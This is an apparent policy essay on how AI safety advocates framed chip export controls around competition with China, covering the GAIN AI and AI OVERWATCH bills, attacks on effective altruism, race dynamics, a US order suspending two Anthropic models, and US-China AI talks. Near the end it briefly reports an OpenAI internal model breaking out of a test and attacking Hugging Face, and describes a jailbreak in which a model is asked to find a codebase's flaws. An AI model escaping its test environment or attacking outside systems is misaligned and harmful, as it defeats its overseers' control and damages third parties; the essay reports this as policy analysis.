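CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, questioned whether the bill had much to do with security. Howell argued that because the government already allowed H20 sales, a rule about who could buy the chips first was protectionism. He added that the paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans too. China hawks in Congress did not accept the premise, because they thought the government should never have allowed those sales.

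The Senate passed its defence act in October with the GAIN AI Act included. Sacks had been pressing Republican senators to remove the bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration feared it would undermine a plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell them to China. On 3 December Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) reports that negotiators then dropped the bill from the final act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

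That same month the administration said it would let China buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials decide on H200 licences case by case, and exports to China may not exceed half of American sales. Khawam estimated that China could still acquire nearly 900,000 of these chips, roughly twice the number its own factories were likely to make that year.

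The defeat only partly supports Leicht's doubts. An "America First" argument did not win over the White House, but Sacks's public objections concerned Huawei, market share and trade, and he could have raised them against any sponsor. Many Republican senators were also willing to accept the bill.

Advocates accused of opportunism can defend their motives for supporting chip controls well, but ARI's argument for the controls is harder to defend. People close to the safety movement supported chip controls when Biden was president, and Republican hawks had their own reasons to support them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States. Feith, a former official of Trump's National Security Council, made a similar case for export controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate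 Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). However, Carson's point about accelerating American research has little to do with safeguards and was well suited to a Republican Senate.

### From GAIN to AI OVERWATCH

The dispute continued over the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced. Its January 2026 version treated chips much as American law treats weapons. Officials would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing H200s for China, and Congress could block the sale by a joint resolution. Officials would have to refuse a licence for anything more powerful, including the best Blackwell chips. The president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens Congress's power to block sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped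 a sale.

Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Sacks shared a post that called it an assault on the president's authority and commented, "Correct." In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers had published strikingly similar attacks, two of which contained the same typo. Several described the bill as a Democratic scheme, although most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions", but nobody has established who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

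By July Banks had put a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill. He gave Trump much of the credit in his description of it, which appears in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill now "affirms" the president's policy of withholding the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months. It also revives part of GAIN by requiring the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced chips do not reduce American supply. FDD Action (2026) had praised that provision in April, arguing that American orders should come before Chinese ones. ARI also welcomed the bill, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Banks seems to have done roughly what Leicht recommended, although Banks was a China hawk and had no reputation as a safety advocate to overcome.

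### The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026

In September 2026 the administration began to attack effective altruism by name. On 14 September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

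These attacks were mainly a response to calls to slow AI down. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, places them just after several prominent figures, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked for slower development because of catastrophic risks. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Neither Trump nor the Defense Department was responding to an argument for chip controls. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

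The vocabulary was older, however. Nvidia had used "doomer" when opposing chip limits a year earlier, and Sacks had been talking about the "Doomer Industrial Complex" since 2025. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made a complaint that fits neither dispute, accusing effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the American military. As Leicht had warned, the security framing had clearly not protected the movement's reputation. But by then some of the best-known people in AI were openly asking for restraint, so officials had no hidden agenda to uncover.

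The attacks did not stop the chip bills. Tim Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, when he agreed to attach three of them to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Congress has not yet passed it. At a hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against GAIN, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the comment, Faisal reported.

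Leicht feared that safety organisations would lose the trust of Democrats by courting Republicans. That has not happened over chips, which both parties already wanted to keep from China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott telling the hearing that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She supports all three chip bills too.

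## The charge that the security case feeds a race

Another group of critics cares less about why safety organisations talked about China than about the effects. They fear race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to cut safety measures for fear of falling behind. Put together from several writers, their argument has four steps:

1. When AI safety advocates talk about China, they strengthen officials' belief that the United States is in a race.
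2. That belief leads officials to weaken or reject safety rules.
3. It also makes agreement with China harder.
4. These losses are greater than anything chip controls gain.

The critics need to show that advocates helped cause at least one of two kinds of harm, to rules at home or to agreement with China.

### Who persuaded Washington that it was in a race

The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and three co-authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage (a lead that no rival could ever challenge) a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in such a race could start one. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, but the article still lists the foundation among those who seem to have shaped the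 Biden administration's thinking.

The argument that the race is a "fiction" rests mainly on Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through existing industries. It does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also not centralised the country's computing power, as a state crash programme would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

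Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. But Helen Toner, then running CSET, took a similar view when she spoke to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025. She was happy to call the two countries competitors, but said that a race has a finish line, and that AI has one only if the first system able to improve itself settles who wins. She thought it unclear whether AI would develop that way.

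Most of the evidence about who spread the belief concerns companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators were considering how to regulate Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned them about Chinese competitors. In 2025 OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

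The companies and the safety movement partly overlap, though. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against an all-out national project. Dario Amodei runs a company that competes for customers and has also been one of the movement's most influential voices on China.

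Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* puts more of the blame on the movement itself. The 2024 article accuses think tanks close to effective altruism of pushing a "hawkish anti-China agenda" in the Biden White House, and points to CSET's part in the 2022 chip controls. CSET's part in the controls shows that it influenced a policy, but is weaker evidence that it spread belief in a race, since the centre had argued in some of its early research that Washington was overestimating Chinese AI.

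The safety groups that wrote about staying ahead in March 2025 were addressing officials who already believed in a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Advocates who used this tactic probably made the belief in a race somewhat more respectable, but they did not create it. They probably had more influence under Biden, when CSET's alumni held senior posts.

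### What the belief does to safety rules

Opponents of regulation have used China as an argument against more than SB 1047 and Biden's order. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". It is less clear whether these opponents would have accepted safety rules if nobody had mentioned China, because companies that dislike regulation can also complain about its cost.

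Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race has lowered the standard of safety that people expect of AI, above all in the military. They blame safety organisations as well as companies. They compare AI with nuclear power. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to establish how much risk the public would accept from reactors. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then test a design against a limit, and elected representatives and regulators had a say in setting such limits, despite the arms race with the Soviet Union.

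Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers choose the limits themselves and borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. Google DeepMind, for example, used the term "safety case" for a way of setting targets, though it normally means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The comparison with nuclear power is a good reply to the claim that competition makes strict rules impossible. But most of the paper's examples concern companies and the Pentagon, and the paper does not trace any lower military standard to what a safety group said about China. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider the risk of extinction speculative, so they would object to much of the movement's programme even if China never came up.

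Some defenders of regulation accept that America is competing with China but argue that safety rules would hardly affect the result. By one estimate, the bills under debate in 2025 would have raised AI companies' costs by about 1%, and independent audits and chip location checks might add another 1%. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American lead far more, yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules favour such sales. The estimates are rough, critics think 1% is much too low for location checks, and neither figure covers a cap on the compute that companies may use to train a model. But if the estimates are even roughly right, an official who believes in the race still has no good reason to reject the lighter rules.

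### Whether it made agreement with China harder

Some critics within effective altruism object that American security is not the same as international security. A country that fears permanent American dominance has a reason to develop AI faster and take more risks, and other countries may join it. The critics accept export controls and think Washington could combine them with negotiation. They would prefer to treat particular dangers, such as the open release of very capable models, as security threats, rather than every advance in AI.

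Transformer gives an example from the summer of 2025. The White House published an AI Action Plan that began by saying the United States was in a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark about a White House document, but the Future of Life Institute had also written about "maintaining global dominance" in its submission on the plan four months earlier.

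Toner gave Wiblin several other reasons why the two governments were barely talking. China suspended talks when it was angry, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, because it knew the Americans wanted the talks more. American diplomats doubted that agreements would hold. In 2015 Xi Jinping had promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and by general consensus the thefts resumed within months. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans sent some of their best AI specialists and the Chinese sent diplomats who specialised in America. All of this happened before safety groups rewrote their proposals for Trump.

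In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggested that Trump should negotiate an "AI deal" with China. Miles Brundage had been a policy researcher at OpenAI. Under the proposal, America would keep competing but assure Beijing that it did not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. The two countries would agree on guardrails against catastrophe and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking compute. Brundage and Werner feared that without such assurance, China might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or build a giant data centre faster than America could.

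They thought Trump might be better placed than a conventional president to make the deal because he was less attached to the liberal international order that China resents. They also appealed to Trump in terms of American interests. Advocates could therefore invoke national security without calling for dominance.

### What chip controls offer in return

Amodei made the best-known case for the controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that China would need millions of chips to match the most advanced American systems. If it could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become lasting.

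Others in the movement want a lead because it would leave time for caution. Export controls don't make the leader use that time to be careful, so the safety case for them also depends on domestic rules.

Brundage and Werner accepted that the controls had slowed China down but thought they were "only postponing the inevitable". Chinese companies had learned to do more with fewer chips. Ten times the computing power also gives much less than ten times the performance, so the leader gains less from each further expansion. The delay could still be useful, and Brundage and Werner wanted to use it for negotiation.

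Toner's doubts are more awkward for supporters of the controls, because her institute had supplied much of the early analysis. She told Wiblin there was "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support without a precise goal. She put China's lag at roughly nine months, perhaps more. That might be a success if the aim is to gain time for safety tests, but not if it is lasting dominance.

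*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to the writer Zilan Qian, argues that the controls make catastrophe less likely by limiting who can build dangerous AI, even if many supporters simply want to weaken China. It says Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to agree, because the controls also decide which country holds the technology. But it argues that cooperation can continue through other people, since RAND can work on controls while Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, works on contacts between the two countries.

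The reply concedes that denying China the frontier models of the time hindered cooperation for little benefit, because those models did not seem dangerous. That concession looks dated given the models of 2026. The reply's point about motives holds for the controls themselves, but critics of race language object largely to how advocates argued for them. Bad arguments can do damage elsewhere even when the policy they support is good.

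Nobody has measured the gains or the losses well enough to compare them. Anyone who says that advocates' words did little to encourage the race should be equally modest about how much credit the advocates deserve for the controls.

### The end of the diffusion rule

In May 2025, the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips. Leicht observed that officials justified the decision with the same talk of winning the AI race that AI policy groups had used for months. The decision opened the way to large chip sales to the Gulf, the opposite of what most of those groups wanted. OpenAI described its own project in the United Arab Emirates as "rooted in democratic values". Toner pointed out that Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gives the country 18 out of 100, and that China has close military and commercial ties in the region.

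The same language could support both policies because people disagreed about what winning meant. Amodei thought America would win by having the most capable systems and keeping the chips for them away from China. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips widely. An advocate who convinces an official that there is a race cannot control which definition of winning the official adopts.

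This is the critics' best example, but it does not show that advocates caused the decision. Nvidia wanted the rule gone, and the administration was discarding Biden's AI policies anyway. Leicht claimed only that advocates had given officials some cover, and he warned against overstating even that.

### Anthropic's models go offline

By the middle of 2026, the government was restricting AI models themselves. On 12 June, it used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the government's use of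 export controls.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It warned that recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

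The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, following a review of the security concerns (Brittany Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* records two explanations from the time. Anthropic's sympathisers suspected revenge for the company's limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models, while its critics said it had got the regulation it asked for. Jacobin thought the company and the White House were closer than they looked, since Anthropic had long urged officials to treat trade and industrial policy as matters of national security.

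In *Locked Down*, Leicht offered a wider explanation based on securitisation, the process by which a topic comes to be treated as a security threat, with more secrecy and more executive power. He expected it to advance one incident at a time, with officials taking fright and overreaching, then partly retreating after protests but keeping some of the new control. The administration had already stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to a restricted programme, and had told OpenAI to delay a release. An executive order had put the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying, in charge of deciding which models are a security matter. It also gave the government about four weeks with new models before release, on a nominally voluntary basis.

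Leicht considered much of this unavoidable, and some of it justified. One of OpenAI's internal models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But he feared that safety decisions would move to intelligence agencies, where outside experts could neither see the evidence nor object. After the attack, two independent safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the investigation. Leicht doubted that an intelligence agency would investigate as well as they would. He wanted Congress to pass a modest law quickly, and he wanted civilian agencies and outside evaluators to keep a role.

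In his account, the models' abilities were mostly responsible, and the timing supports him. Safety groups had made the security case for more than a year without persuading the White House to restrict American models, and had lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act. Officials acted when the models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks worried about cyberattacks. Sacks fought the executive order but managed only to delay it slightly and shorten the government's review.

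The security framing may have mattered more for the form of the June order, which applied only to foreigners. If Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, they were inadequate for American users too, and a safety rule would have covered everyone. But a simpler explanation is that the government already had the power to impose export controls, while Congress had passed no law for blocking an unsafe release. Safety groups had asked for such a law in 2023 and 2024, and several stopped in 2025.

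### Talks with China in late 2026

Three months after the order against Anthropic, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it AI.

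Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that year he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but America set the global standard, so an official can evidently believe in the race and still negotiate. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, a direct example of the link critics draw between race thinking and weaker safety rules.

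Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global AI regulation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

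Four years of chip controls had not stopped China from negotiating. Brundage and Werner were right that Trump might be willing to make a deal, though he has so far agreed to much less than they proposed. None of these agreements limits how powerful a system either country may build, and neither government has said how it would check that the other is keeping its promises.
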